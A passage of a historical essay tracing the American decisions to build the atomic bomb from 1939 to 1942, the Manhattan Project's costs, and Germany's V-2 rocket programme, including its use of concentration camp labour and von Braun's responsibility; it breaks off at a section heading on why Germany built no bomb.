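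Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt, took the letter to the White House on 11 October. Gosling writes that Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but was convinced over breakfast the next day. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American museum of atomic history, Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted to "see the Nazis don't blow us up". Roosevelt then set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards. Although fear of Germany had led to the committee's creation, it moved slowly.

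### Two years of small grants

Szilard, Wigner and the physicist Edward Teller, also a Hungarian refugee, attended the committee's first meeting on 21 October 1939. Five days later, in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, Szilard (1939) proposed to Briggs a pile of about 100 tonnes of graphite and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide. He admitted that nobody could predict whether it would work. The committee recommended that the government buy fifty tons of uranium oxide but only four tons of graphite, whereas the pile that finally worked in Chicago contained 400 tons of graphite. The first money, $6,000, arrived in February 1940.

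According to the Nuclear Museum, the committee gained some momentum in April 1940, when its members learned of the uranium research at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute. In May the *New York Times* reported that every German scientist in the field had orders to drop all other work. *The Nazi Atomic Bomb* (Preston, 2016) quotes another newspaper's reprint of the story, along with a Yale professor's opinion that any practical use was far off, if it ever came. The professor's doubts were closer to the general view. Most of the American work in 1939 and 1940 took place in university laboratories, and private foundations paid for most of it.

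In June 1940 Bush took over the committee as part of a new organisation for defence research. He stopped publication on uranium, as Szilard had long wanted. He also barred foreign-born scientists from membership for security reasons, which excluded the refugees who had raised the alarm.

Ord puts total American spending before September 1942 at only $15 million, and most of it probably came late. The contracts Bush listed for Roosevelt in March 1942 add up to about $2.6 million, and the largest was $400,000 for thirty tons of uranium metal. Szilard blamed the administrators. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) wrote that the Americans had been far ahead of other countries in October 1939 and had presumably lost the advantage since. But the administrators had reason to be cautious, because they had no workable design for a bomb. In 1939 even Fermi thought the physicists might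 be pursuing an impossible goal.

Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron and ran a large laboratory at Berkeley, tried to speed up the work in early 1941. His chemists had just identified element 94, and he planned to turn one of his cyclotrons into a machine for separating uranium-235. He won over Karl Compton, who warned Bush that Germany was undoubtedly making progress and that Briggs was too slow. Bush responded by asking the National Academy of Sciences for a review, led by Compton's brother Arthur.

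In May 1941 Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that "we must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage" of using fission first, and that the struggle might last a decade or more. His committee asked for a strongly intensified effort over the next six months. It estimated that a usable chain reaction would cost about two million dollars, and warned that spending much less would leave the Americans behind other countries. It did not expect a bomb before 1945, and it discussed only a bomb using slow neutrons, which would have produced a fizzle. It also assured the government that the work took few physicists away from other defence projects, since most of those at Columbia and Chicago, apparently including Fermi and Szilard, were not qualified for important posts elsewhere. Despite its warning about an enemy lead, the review disappointed Bush, who wanted evidence that uranium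 would pay off in a war that might be close. A second review in July gave him no more evidence.

### How the British made the bomb a practical problem

In Britain, Frisch and Peierls had already written their memorandum in March 1940, apparently within a few days. They considered what fast neutrons would do in a lump of pure uranium-235, whereas other physicists had concentrated on natural uranium or had supposed that a bomb would need slow neutrons. They put the critical mass at less than a kilogram. Because that estimate was so low, a government could now consider paying to separate uranium-235, which had previously seemed unrealistic.

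They had no information that anyone in Germany had the same idea, but they thought it quite conceivable because the data were all in print. No shelter would protect people on a large scale, so they thought the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another one. The first serious argument for building the weapon was therefore deterrence, and it did not depend on any knowledge of a German project.

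The MAUD committee tested these ideas for over a year. In July 1941 it reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. It recommended enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force a uranium gas through a membrane with millions of tiny holes. The lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. The committee rejected the other enrichment methods and plutonium.

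Bush and his deputy for defence research, the chemist and Harvard president James Conant, received a draft in July through their London office. Another copy went to Briggs, who filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. When he learned what Briggs had done, he went directly to Lawrence, who took up the cause.

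When colleagues showed Conant plans for a bomb in September 1941, he replied, according to the Nuclear Museum, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." His "if" made the case for racing Germany depend on whether a bomb could be built. The German danger had been widely discussed for two years, but it gave Conant no reason to spend money until somebody could say how a bomb would work and roughly what it would take.

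Bush met Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, before Compton's committee had finished a third review. According to Gosling, Bush described the British findings, the likely cost and duration, and how uncertain all of this was. He had no intelligence about Germany. Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and at what price, but to come back before starting production. Roosevelt also limited discussion of policy to a few people, among them Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff.

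*The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, treats this meeting as the fundamental decision to go ahead. Hewlett and Anderson had access to secret files, and the commission's officials could ask for changes to the book. Other writers have pointed instead to a later handwritten note, usually dated 19 January 1942, in which Roosevelt returned a report to Bush with an "OK". Reed thinks the month may be June, but the date matters little because work was already under way by January. The October meeting took place two months before Pearl Harbor, so the United States chose to look seriously for a bomb while it was still at peace with Germany.

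Compton's third review followed on 6 November. It confirmed the main British conclusions, though its estimate of the critical mass ranged widely, from 2 to 100 kilograms. It put the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at an estimated $50 million to $100 million.

### Every method at once

*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) is the best evidence of how little the Americans knew about the German project. In this progress report of 9 March, Bush, who was in charge of the American project, wrote that the Americans might be in a race, but that "I have no indication of the status of the enemy program". He had taken no definite steps to find out. He was growing more confident because physicists in American laboratories now expected a more powerful bomb from less material. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence".

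By May 1942 Bush and Conant had four ways of making the explosive but could not tell which was best. Gaseous diffusion needed a membrane that nobody could yet make. The centrifuge method would need tens of thousands of machines. Lawrence's electromagnetic method sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply; it worked, but yielded only tiny amounts. The fourth way was to make plutonium in a pile, but no pile had yet sustained a chain reaction. On 23 May Conant met the heads of the programmes, and they recommended building pilot plants for all four methods and planning for full production.

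Hershberg, in *Conant & the Bomb*, an extract from his biography of Conant, quotes a letter in which Conant described the choice to Bush. Conant could back all four methods at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, or bet on one and perhaps end up with no bomb. He argued for backing all four. American results now made several methods look likely to succeed, so he reasoned that the Germans would probably succeed too. They had started in 1939 with the same facts and still had plenty of competent scientists, so they might be as much as a year ahead, though hardly more. If a dozen bombs could decide the war, for instance by opening the way for an invasion of England, it mattered greatly who had them first, and Conant warned that "three months' delay might be fatal."

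Conant had three pieces of evidence. British intelligence believed that the Germans had seized a ton of heavy water, reports since 1940 had described German work on the problem, and intercepted instructions to German agents in the United States showed an interest in atomic weapons. This evidence fits a research project like the one Germany had, but none of it pointed to a factory. The instructions could as easily mean that the Germans were asking whether a bomb was possible. The estimate that Germany was a year ahead rested on its early start and the possibility that it had kept going at full speed.

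Conant did not treat the conclusion as certain. He told Bush that if the military thought a dozen or two bombs would only supplement other weapons, there was much less need for haste or for betting heavily. He also worried that if he closed down any of the methods, disappointed scientists might take their case to the country's leading physicists or even to the public, which would end secrecy. Still, Hershberg judges fear of German competition to have been the main argument. This makes sense, because uncertainty about which method would work was a reason to test several of them, but only a deadline made it necessary to build them all at once.

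Conant later played down his part. In a 1965 interview held by the Nuclear Museum, he told a journalist that he "didn't recommend anything" and that the answer was in what the panel had written. The programme heads did make the recommendation together, but Conant's letter of May 1942 is the better guide to his reasoning because he wrote it at the time, to the person who had to act on it.

After Wallace, Stimson and Marshall had approved Conant's views, Bush copied them word for word into his 13 June report to Roosevelt. It proposed an $85 million plan that included a pile, a heavy-water plant and plants for all three kinds of enrichment. Roosevelt approved it within days and asked only whether Bush had the money. The documents tie this decision more closely to a supposed German lead than any other decision made before 1943.

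### Compton's warning of June 1942

On 22 June, Arthur Compton sent Bush the most frightening forecast of the period, warning that the threat of German bombs was more imminent than anyone had supposed. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he wrote, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bomb was due. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany, and in the same memorandum he asked for more effort to collect it. He had worked out how fast the Americans could have gone with an earlier start and no delays, and assumed the Germans had worked at that speed. The next day, Heisenberg and Döpel's pile in Leipzig blew up, destroying the supplies for their experiments.

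The warning also served Compton's own programme. He ran the plutonium work in Chicago, which competed with the enrichment methods for money and materials. Conant distrusted it, suspecting that some of its backers cared as much about nuclear power as about a bomb. Karl Compton's letter of 1941 had likewise helped Lawrence. Harold Urey, who headed the work on diffusion and centrifuges, gave similar warnings. There is no sign that any of them was insincere about the German danger or their own methods, but the danger was a good argument for those methods, and Bush heard about Germany mainly from people who stood to gain if he was alarmed.

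Roosevelt had already approved the plan to pursue every method when Compton wrote his memorandum, so the memorandum could only add to the pressure to carry out the plan faster. By December the project's leaders thought Compton's forecast was wrong.

### Fear of radioactive poisons

Germany could have done harm with a pile even without a bomb. In his review of May 1941, Compton had listed three military uses of fission, the first of which would be scattering intensely radioactive material over enemy territory from aircraft. A pile inevitably produces such material. Compton's committee thought this use might follow within about a year of the first chain reaction, so in 1943 at the earliest. It expected engines for ships to take at least three years from the first chain reaction.

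The committee had an American weapon in mind, but its reasoning applied equally to Germany. The reports about heavy water were weak evidence of a uranium-235 bomb, but they did suggest a pile, and a country with a large enough pile could poison a city with radioactive material without enriching uranium or designing a bomb. This fear was in one way better founded than the fear of a bomb, since the Germans really were trying to build a pile. It was still present before the Normandy landings in June 1944, when the US Army sent radiation detectors to Britain in case the Germans had contaminated the beaches. The Germans had no means of doing so, because none of their piles ever ran.

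### From pilot plants to factories

Groves took command in September 1942 and wanted the methods chosen by the end of the year. In November the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge because the test machines vibrated until parts of them failed, a reason unrelated to Germany. They also decided to take the three remaining methods, gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the pile, straight to full-scale plants. A committee of engineers, most of them from the DuPont chemical company, then reviewed the whole project and favoured gaseous diffusion and the pile, with only a small electromagnetic plant. Conant won a compromise on the electromagnetic plant.

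In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (15 December 1942), Bush and the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw Groves, made the case for the next step. The committee now thought that an efficient bomb would need about 25 kilograms of material instead of five to ten. In June it had hoped to narrow four methods to one or two within six months, but it now thought it unsafe to pursue fewer than three. The estimated cost had risen to about $400 million. The committee saw a good chance of producing bombs at a steady rate by the first half of 1945 if the project had the highest priority for materials and labour.

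The committee had little to report under the heading "German Activity". It noted that Germany had started in 1939 and had raised heavy water output in Norway after occupying the country. It considered a German bomb in 1943 "highly improbable". It thought Germany might still be six months or a year ahead, but that American energy could make up the difference "if the race is long enough", so it welcomed any technical obstacle that delayed both countries. It conceded that such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". The United States was already ahead when the committee wrote this, since Fermi's pile in Chicago had sustained a chain reaction two weeks earlier.

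Concern about Germany also influenced the choice of methods. One of the committee's reasons for keeping the pile was that "it is one path that the enemy appears to be following". That was a sound inference from the heavy water, though the Germans were progressing slowly.

The report also contains a reason to continue that would still apply if Germany were defeated. The committee wrote that even if the war seemed likely to end before a bomb was ready, the question of whether to go on with the pile would remain. Nations would probably build atomic power plants, those plants might produce an explosive as a by-product, and the United States had to be among the countries that had them. Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December 1942; Gosling puts the sum at $500 million.

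Groves did not let a lack of evidence weaken the case for speed. He later wrote, in a passage that the Nuclear Museum quotes, that until there was positive knowledge to the contrary he had to assume Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of its government and industry. His intelligence chief, Robert Furman, recalled that the project "was built on fear". Yet Groves did not appoint a group to collect intelligence on the German work until late 1943. Ord finds it surprising that countries so afraid of a German bomb did so little spying on it.

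### The size of the Manhattan Project

In the three years after Groves took over, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb as in the three years before. By the end of August 1945 it had spent $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Ord calculates that this equalled only nine days of American wartime military spending. Annual spending on the project peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of gross domestic product.

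The workforce peaked at a little over 125,000 in June 1944, about one in every 500 working people in the country, and roughly half a million people worked on the project at some point. Many soon left. Popp and colleagues report that at Hanford, a remote site with hard conditions, DuPont hired over 94,000 people to maintain an average workforce of 22,500.

Ord's breakdown of the costs, which runs to the end of 1945, shows where the money went.

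| Part of the project | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all plants | 60% |
| – gaseous diffusion plant | 26% |
| – electromagnetic plant | 24% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 20% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Aircraft and crew training | 4% |
| Special materials, heavy water and overheads | 8% |

About two-thirds of the money went on construction. The research that had caused so much argument between 1939 and 1942 took only 8%, across Los Alamos and all the other laboratories.

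The figures also show what it cost to pursue several methods at once. The two main enrichment plants took half of the budget and had produced enough uranium-235 for one bomb by August 1945. The plutonium route was far cheaper and produced more bombs, and according to Ord the first bomb of each kind was ready within three days of the other. With hindsight, the Americans could have skipped enrichment and lost almost no time. But nobody could have known this in 1942, and in 1944, when the simple design for a plutonium bomb turned out to be unworkable, the uranium bomb looked more likely to work.

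Roosevelt approved a plan for $85 million in June 1942 and one for about $400 million to $500 million that December, and the rest of the $1.8 billion followed as the factories grew. No one ever decided to spend the full sum for fear of Germany. Just over half of it was spent in 1944, by which time British intelligence had already concluded that the German project was probably not serious.

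## Von Braun's rockets, the large weapons programme Germany did run

While the Americans were building their uranium and plutonium plants, the German Army was putting money and labour into the V-2. The missile shows how much the German state could commit to an unproven technology, and how poorly it chose its weapons. Like the Americans, the officers in charge believed they had foreign rivals, but their evidence was even weaker than what the Americans had about German uranium.

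### From the Paris Gun to the V-2

Karl Becker became interested in rockets through his work on artillery. He had worked on the Paris Gun, which fired about 320 shells into Paris from 125 kilometres away in 1918, with little military effect. The gun was enormous, yet each shell carried only ten kilograms of explosive. A rocket needs no barrel, so it could in principle carry far more explosive, and carry it further. In 1929 Becker, then a lieutenant colonel at Army Ordnance, began to investigate rockets with a few junior officers, including Walter Dornberger. According to Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, Becker wanted solid-fuel rockets to carry chemical weapons on the battlefield and liquid-fuel missiles to outrange any gun.

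The Treaty of Versailles, which restricted German armaments after the First World War, did not mention rockets. Dornberger later gave this as a reason for the Army's interest in them, but Neufeld told the National WWII Museum that it was unimportant.

Several amateur groups were already building rockets in Germany, and von Braun belonged to the most prominent one, in Berlin. He wanted to travel in space and needed someone to pay for the engines. The Army took him on in late 1932 and gave him a place at its Kummersdorf testing ground. At the first engine test there, just before Christmas, the team lit the fuel with a torch on a long stick, and the explosion wrecked the test stand.

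For the next three years the group had no particular weapon in mind. Dornberger recalls in *The German V-2* (1963) that Becker told him in January 1936 that more money would depend on proof of military value. That March, Dornberger gave von Braun and a colleague a specification based on the Paris Gun. The missile was to carry one tonne of explosive, a hundred times the gun's load, over a distance of 270 kilometres, twice the gun's range. It had to land within about 800 metres of its target, or 0.3% of the range, and fit through every railway tunnel in Europe. The designers calculated that they needed an engine with about 25 tonnes of thrust, while their largest so far produced 1.5 tonnes.

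General Werner von Fritsch, the Army's commander-in-chief, approved the concept the same year. He was an artilleryman, as were many of the Army's leaders. Göring's air force, the Luftwaffe, also wanted rockets for its aircraft, and its political influence helped secure the money for a joint research centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. The centre opened in May 1937 with about 300 people. By 1943 almost 17,000 worked there, according to Dornberger.

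Peenemünde brought laboratories, workshops, test stands and a wind tunnel together under one management, whereas the Uranium Club was scattered and had no comparable centre. Von Braun was Peenemünde's technical director from the age of 25. Unlike Heisenberg, he had a full-time organisation whose only purpose was to build a working rocket.

### The fight for priority, 1939–1943

General Walther von Brauchitsch, who succeeded Fritsch, had once been Dornberger's commander. In November 1938 he ordered a factory built at Peenemünde for a missile that had never flown. On 5 September 1939, four days after the invasion of Poland, he signed an order, apparently drafted by Dornberger, that called the project "particularly urgent for national defense". In return, Brauchitsch wanted the missile ready for use by September 1941, two years earlier than planned. He did not consult Hitler about either order.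 In October Becker brought the deadline forward again, to May 1941.

On 20 November 1939, Hitler cut Peenemünde's steel quota for 1940 from 6,000 tons a month to 2,000. Neufeld shows from the Army's papers that Hitler ordered development and construction to continue within the smaller quota, although Dornberger later wrote that Hitler had dropped the project from the priority list. The Polish campaign had left the Army short of ammunition, steel was scarce, and Hitler wanted Army Ordnance to deal with more urgent work. Neufeld considers the decision perfectly valid. The cut hurt the laboratories much less than the factory, which shrank from three assembly halls to one.

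The project's priority changed repeatedly in 1940 because every service wanted its own weapons in the top category. When that category became overcrowded, the authorities created a higher one. A July 1940 list omitted Peenemünde, and the Army had it restored two weeks later under the heading of munitions in short supply. In September the project fell to third priority, and suppliers began to write that they could not fulfil its contracts. Army protests raised it to second priority within weeks. By March 1941 development was back in the highest category, with the factory one level below.

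By then the Luftwaffe had failed to defeat Britain and had lost many bombers trying. Dornberger had first presented the missile as a weapon against railway yards, airfields and warehouses. In June 1941 he began to promote it as a replacement for bombers over London and the port cities, and soon he also stressed the damage it would do to morale. On 20 August he and von Braun made this argument to Hitler and presented a film. Hitler called the missile "of revolutionary importance for the conduct of warfare in the whole world".

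Hitler also said that a few thousand missiles a year would be useless and asked for hundreds of thousands. Planners soon found that this would take up the whole German aircraft industry, and the Army eventually set its target at 5,000 a year without telling him. The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing Neufeld's biography of von Braun in The New York Review of Books, reports that Hitler also questioned whether such a fast shell would explode before it buried itself. Von Braun had not considered the problem, and the engineers never fully solved it. Dornberger admitted that most V-2s just made a big hole in the ground.

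A ground test in March 1942 destroyed the first missile, and launches in June and August failed. On 29 September Dornberger warned the staff at Peenemünde that Hitler did not believe in the guidance system and that even the head of Army Ordnance was beginning to doubt them. Four days later a missile flew 190 kilometres. Hitler approved plans for mass production in November, and by 22 December he had approved production itself.

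Von Braun's missile received the highest priority rating on 2 June 1943, and by 11 June a ministry document ranked it above all other armaments. Von Braun and Dornberger met Hitler at his headquarters on 7 July, and Hitler was delighted by the film of the successful flight. The popular story that they won him over at this meeting comes from Dornberger, who wrote that Hitler had held the project back because of a dream that no such rocket would ever reach England, and that he apologised at the meeting. Dornberger is the only source for the dream.

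### Why the missile was late

Dornberger argued that official neglect made the V-2 at least two years late. Neufeld thinks the priority disputes delayed it by a few months at most, and that competition among the many projects with top priority may have added a few more. He finds only three occasions, all in 1940, when the disputes seriously disrupted contracts for important parts. The guidance department reported that it had still reached its goals "almost everywhere" that year. A special unit formed in late 1941 let Peenemünde recall engineers and craftsmen from the front.

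The disputes delayed the factory, but this made little difference because the missile was not ready for production. Crews who fired V-2s over Poland in the winter of 1943–44 found that many broke up as they fell back through the atmosphere. Dornberger himself reported that about 10% of the missiles fell back onto the launch site, 20% exploded on the way up, and 40% flew the whole course and then blew apart two or three miles above the ground. Vibration was opening an electrical relay and loosening fuel pipes, and the heat of re-entry was weakening the metal skin. The engineers took months to work this out because until late 1943 they had no equipment to send readings back from a missile in flight. They made about 60,000 design changes between the start of preparations for mass production and the end of the war.

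These details make Neufeld's explanation much more convincing than Dornberger's. With more steel in 1940, Germany would have finished the factory earlier, but the factory would then have produced missiles that did not work. Dornberger had also promised impossible dates to keep the project alive, and when the engineers missed them he could blame Hitler.

### The supposed missile race

Becker and Dornberger had argued since the 1930s, with very little information, that other countries were developing missiles and that Germany must not fall behind. In December 1939, while trying to reverse the steel cut, Dornberger claimed that France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had intensive programmes with military support. He wrote that Germany would lose its "uncontested lead of a few years".

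In August 1940 Dornberger offered some evidence. The occupation authorities had found secret experiments by a French rocket pioneer, Robert Esnault-Pelterie, and news of the American pioneer Robert Goddard had stopped in 1938. Dornberger wrongly took the lack of news to mean that the US War Department had stepped in. Soviet physicists drew a similar conclusion, correctly, from the silence in the nuclear journals.

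Goddard had launched the first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926, but he worked with a handful of assistants, mostly on private grants, and none of his rockets reached an altitude of three kilometres. During the war he worked mainly for the US Navy on rockets to help aircraft take off. A group at the California Institute of Technology had begun experiments in 1936, and it too spent the first years of the war on take-off rockets. It became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 1944 and turned to long-range missiles for the Army. The Army's other large missile project, a General Electric contract called Hermes, began in November 1944, two months after the first V-2s fell on London. The Americans were therefore responding to an existing German missile.

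Dornberger continued to believe in a rocket race with the United States, or at least to use it as an argument. In September 1941 he told Fritz Todt, Speer's predecessor as armaments minister, that Germany had to keep its lead "if we want to beat the Americans". Hitler seems to have believed in the race too. In January 1943 he ordered urgent experiments to see whether jamming radio guidance beams could protect Germany from American rockets.

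Neufeld calls this belief an ironic mirror image of the assumptions behind the Manhattan Project, "but with less cause". The Americans knew that an institute in Berlin was working on uranium, whereas Dornberger had little evidence besides a lack of news. In both countries the warnings often came from people who wanted money for their own projects. But the race had less influence on German decisions than on American ones. Dornberger's appeal failed to restore the steel in 1939 and failed to stop the project from falling to third priority in September 1940. By late 1942 fear of American missiles was probably one of Hitler's reasons for approving production, along with his wish to avenge the bombing of German cities.

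### What the V-2 cost

Nobody has found complete accounts for the programme. The usual figure of two billion marks is an estimate from Neufeld's *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), in a passage reprinted on the military history website Weapons and Warfare. He starts with 300 million marks to build Peenemünde, a figure Dornberger and von Braun gave in May 1945. Running the centre cost 13 million marks a month in mid-1944, or about 150 million a year, though less earlier in the war. The main factory charged about 450 million for nearly 6,000 missiles, without warheads or guidance systems.

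Even if Peenemünde had cost 150 million marks a year throughout the war, these items would come to only about 1.6 billion. There are no reliable figures for the rest of the estimate, which covers launch vehicles, training, bunkers, liquid-oxygen plants and other factories. Neufeld thinks two billion may be too low. But Dornberger wrote in 1963 that the 300 million had covered running Peenemünde as well as building it, which would lower the total.

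Converting the sum into dollars adds more uncertainty. Popp and colleagues use a 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, which gives $0.8 billion. Neufeld uses the old gold-standard rate of 4.2, which he calls problematic, and gets about half a billion dollars, a quarter of the cost of the Manhattan Project. Comparing the burdens also requires allowing for the size of each economy. Popp and colleagues put the 1940 gross domestic product of the United States at $943 billion and Germany's at $414 billion, both in 1990 prices. The American economy was thus about 2.3 times as large, so the German cost has to be multiplied by 2.3 to find the sum that would have been an equal burden on the United States.

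| | At 2.5 marks to the dollar | At 4.2 marks to the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Two billion marks in dollars | $0.8 billion | $0.48 billion |
| Equivalent burden on the American economy of 1940 | $1.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Share of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion | about 90% | about 55% |

At the first rate, the two programmes therefore look like about equal burdens on their economies, while at the second the V-2 was a little over half as heavy a burden. Neufeld nevertheless judges the burdens roughly equal, because he compares the economies at their wartime peak. This is reasonable because the American economy grew much faster than the German one after 1940, and both programmes spent most of their money late in the war. Slave labour also kept the price of the missiles down, so a total in marks understates the resources Germany used. The comparison is too rough to give a precise ratio,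 but it does show that Germany could sustain a weapons programme on something like the American scale, relative to the size of its economy.

### Slave labour and what von Braun knew

In April 1943 the committee planning V-2 production recommended using concentration camp prisoners. Dornberger and the managers of the Peenemünde factory willingly adopted the idea, and a small camp opened inside the factory in June. The programme's leaders made this choice before the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, gained much influence over the programme, though the engineers later blamed the SS.

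On the night of 17 August 1943, about 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde. They killed 735 people by Dornberger's count, more than 500 of them foreign construction workers in a nearby camp. Hitler ordered production to move underground, and the authorities chose a mine near Nordhausen in central Germany for the factory, which was called the Mittelwerk. The SS brought prisoners from Buchenwald to enlarge the tunnels and held them in a camp called Dora, which later became the centre of a larger camp system called Mittelbau.

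At first the prisoners slept in the tunnels where they worked, among the dust and fumes of constant blasting. They had little water and used oil barrels cut in half as toilets. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp in Depth* gives 5 registered deaths for September 1943 and 669 for the following January. By the end of that winter 3,000 prisoners had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where they died too. Conditions improved for a while in 1944, after the survivors moved to barracks outside the tunnels. They worsened again the next winter, as food ran short and trains arrived full of dying prisoners from camps further east.

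About 60,000 people passed through the Mittelbau camps, and between 20,000 and 25,000 of them died. Popp and colleagues attribute 20,000 of these deaths to rocket production, which is too many, because thousands of the prisoners died digging tunnels for aircraft factories. Neufeld, in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 deaths at Mittelbau to V-2 production. That is about twice the number killed by V-2 attacks, which was a little over 5,000. Prisoners also worked at other V-2 sites, where nobody has counted the deaths, but Neufeld thinks there could have been as many as 10,000 more.

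Von Braun had joined the Nazi Party in 1937 and became an SS officer in 1940, after Dornberger advised him not to make trouble by refusing. Neufeld finds little evidence that von Braun shared the party's racism, and thinks he joined because of outside pressure. Von Braun visited the Mittelwerk many times to deal with production problems, though he did not run it. In Air & Space magazine's *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know*, Neufeld says von Braun saw the prisoners and their conditions first-hand and kept working with total commitment. Neufeld doubts von Braun could have done much to help them, but still holds him morally responsible.

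The extent of this responsibility is disputed. In August 1944 von Braun wrote to Albin Sawatzki, a manager at the Mittelwerk, that he had gone to Buchenwald to look for skilled prisoners and had arranged their transfer. Neufeld argues that von Braun's actions that summer may implicate him directly in crimes against humanity. Ernst Stuhlinger, who worked with von Braun in Germany and the United States, rejects this in his exchange with Neufeld, *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor*, and claims to know firsthand what von Braun thought and did. Stuhlinger's recollections, those of a loyal colleague nearly sixty years later, are weaker evidence than the 1944 letter.

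The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, arrested von Braun in March 1944, apparently because he had said while drunk that Germany would probably lose the war and that the main task was to build a spaceship. Dornberger and Speer got him released. After the war, the arrest helped him present himself as a victim of the regime, but it had nothing to do with the prisoners. Neufeld found no evidence that von Braun had taken any risk on their behalf before his arrest.

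Von Braun's colleagues behaved similarly, and few were committed Nazis. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005), a study of daily life at Peenemünde, attributes their acceptance of slave labour to professional ambition, military pressure, fear and a shared belief that the work was essential to the country's survival.

### What the missile achieved

The Army fired about 3,000 V-2s between September 1944 and March 1945, mostly at London and Antwerp. Together they carried little more explosive than a single large British air raid. They also did little to divert the Allies from other work. The British had no defence against the rockets, so they mostly attacked launch and production sites. The V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that the Luftwaffe launched in much greater numbers, cost at most a tenth as much, but the British had to devote considerable effort to shooting it down with fighters and guns.

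In defence of the missile, Dornberger put its price at $38,000, against $1.25 million for a bomber, and wrote that a German bomber survived only about three flights over England in 1940 and 1941. On those figures one bomber cost as much as 33 missiles, and the missiles risked no crew. But the argument also depended on accuracy. By Dornberger's own count, only 74% of the missiles landed within a target circle of 18 miles, though he had specified an error of about half a mile. He also cited General Dwight Eisenhower's opinion that the V-2 could have made the Normandy landings almost impossible if it had come six months earlier. That seems unlikely, because the missile was so inaccurate and often broke up in flight.

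The programme also used resources that Germany needed for its own defence. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official post-war study that Neufeld cites in an extract on Weapons and Warfare, estimated that producing V-1s and V-2s in 1944 and 1945 took the same resources as 24,000 fighters. Germany was then building about 36,000 aircraft a year. Dyson, who spent the war analysing British bomber losses, regarded each V-2 he heard explode as one German fighter wasted. More fighters would not necessarily have changed much because, as Dornberger pointed out, Germany was also short of fuel. Neufeld still concludes that the missiles shortened the war in the Allies' favour.

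### Links with the uranium project

The rocket and uranium programmes had some of the same patrons. Becker headed both the Army Ordnance Office and the Reich Research Council until his death in 1940, according to the Max Planck Society Archive. His successor at Army Ordnance, Leeb, strongly supported Peenemünde but took little interest in uranium. Speer later made decisions about both programmes.

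Neither Neufeld's study of the priority battle nor Dornberger's account records any working contact between von Braun's engineers and the Uranium Club. Dornberger wrote that "there was no nuclear warhead development in Germany". Neufeld concludes that the Germans never connected the missile with nuclear weapons because they did not think an atomic bomb could be built before the war ended. The V-2 could not have carried a bomb like the American ones, which each weighed more than four tonnes.

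### The move to the United States

American officers began collecting V-2 parts and documents before the Soviet Army took over the region around Nordhausen in July 1945. They shipped home enough parts for about a hundred missiles, along with 14 tons of papers that had been hidden in a mine. The same month, the US military set up Project Overcast to bring 350 German specialists to the United States, officially to help defeat Japan. Japan surrendered before any of von Braun's team arrived, but the project went ahead. Von Braun drew up the list of rocket engineers, and in September he flew to the United States with six other Germans. Nearly 120 of his people eventually gathered at Fort Bliss in Texas, where they helped launch captured V-2s.

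In March 1946 Project Paperclip replaced Overcast and allowed the specialists to stay longer. At least 1,000 Germans and Austrians had come by the 1960s, and von Braun's group made up about a fifth of them. The rules excluded people with serious Nazi records, so officials rewrote the security reports on several specialists, including von Braun. When American investigators prepared the Dora war crimes trial of 1947, the Army gave them little help in reaching witnesses at Fort Bliss. Some writers describe this as a Pentagon conspiracy against President Harry Truman's policy. Neufeld thinks the government knowingly put expediency first, and that the approval came from at least Cabinet level.

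The British held Dornberger until 1947 and considered trying him for indiscriminate attacks on civilians, but Allied bombers had killed far more civilians than the V-2. The British did not charge him over slave labour. The Soviet Union recruited some less senior engineers, took thousands of German specialists to Russia by force in October 1946, and launched a rebuilt V-2 a year later.

The US Army moved von Braun's team to Huntsville, Alabama, in 1950. There they developed the Redstone, an improved V-2 with a nuclear warhead, which gave it the destructive power the V-2 had lacked during the war. A version of the Redstone put the first American satellite into orbit in 1958. Von Braun joined NASA in 1960 and led the development of the Saturn V, which carried astronauts to the Moon.

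## Three explanations of why Germany built no bomb

Writers on the German uranium project give three main explanations of why Germany built no bomb: the scientists held back, they misjudged the physics, or the Army reasonably decided that a bomb would come too late for the war. Nearly all of these writers accept that in the winter of 1941–42 the Army declined to build factories. They disagree about why no German scientist pressed for a different decision, as Lawrence, Oliphant and the Compton brothers did in the United States.

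### Restraint

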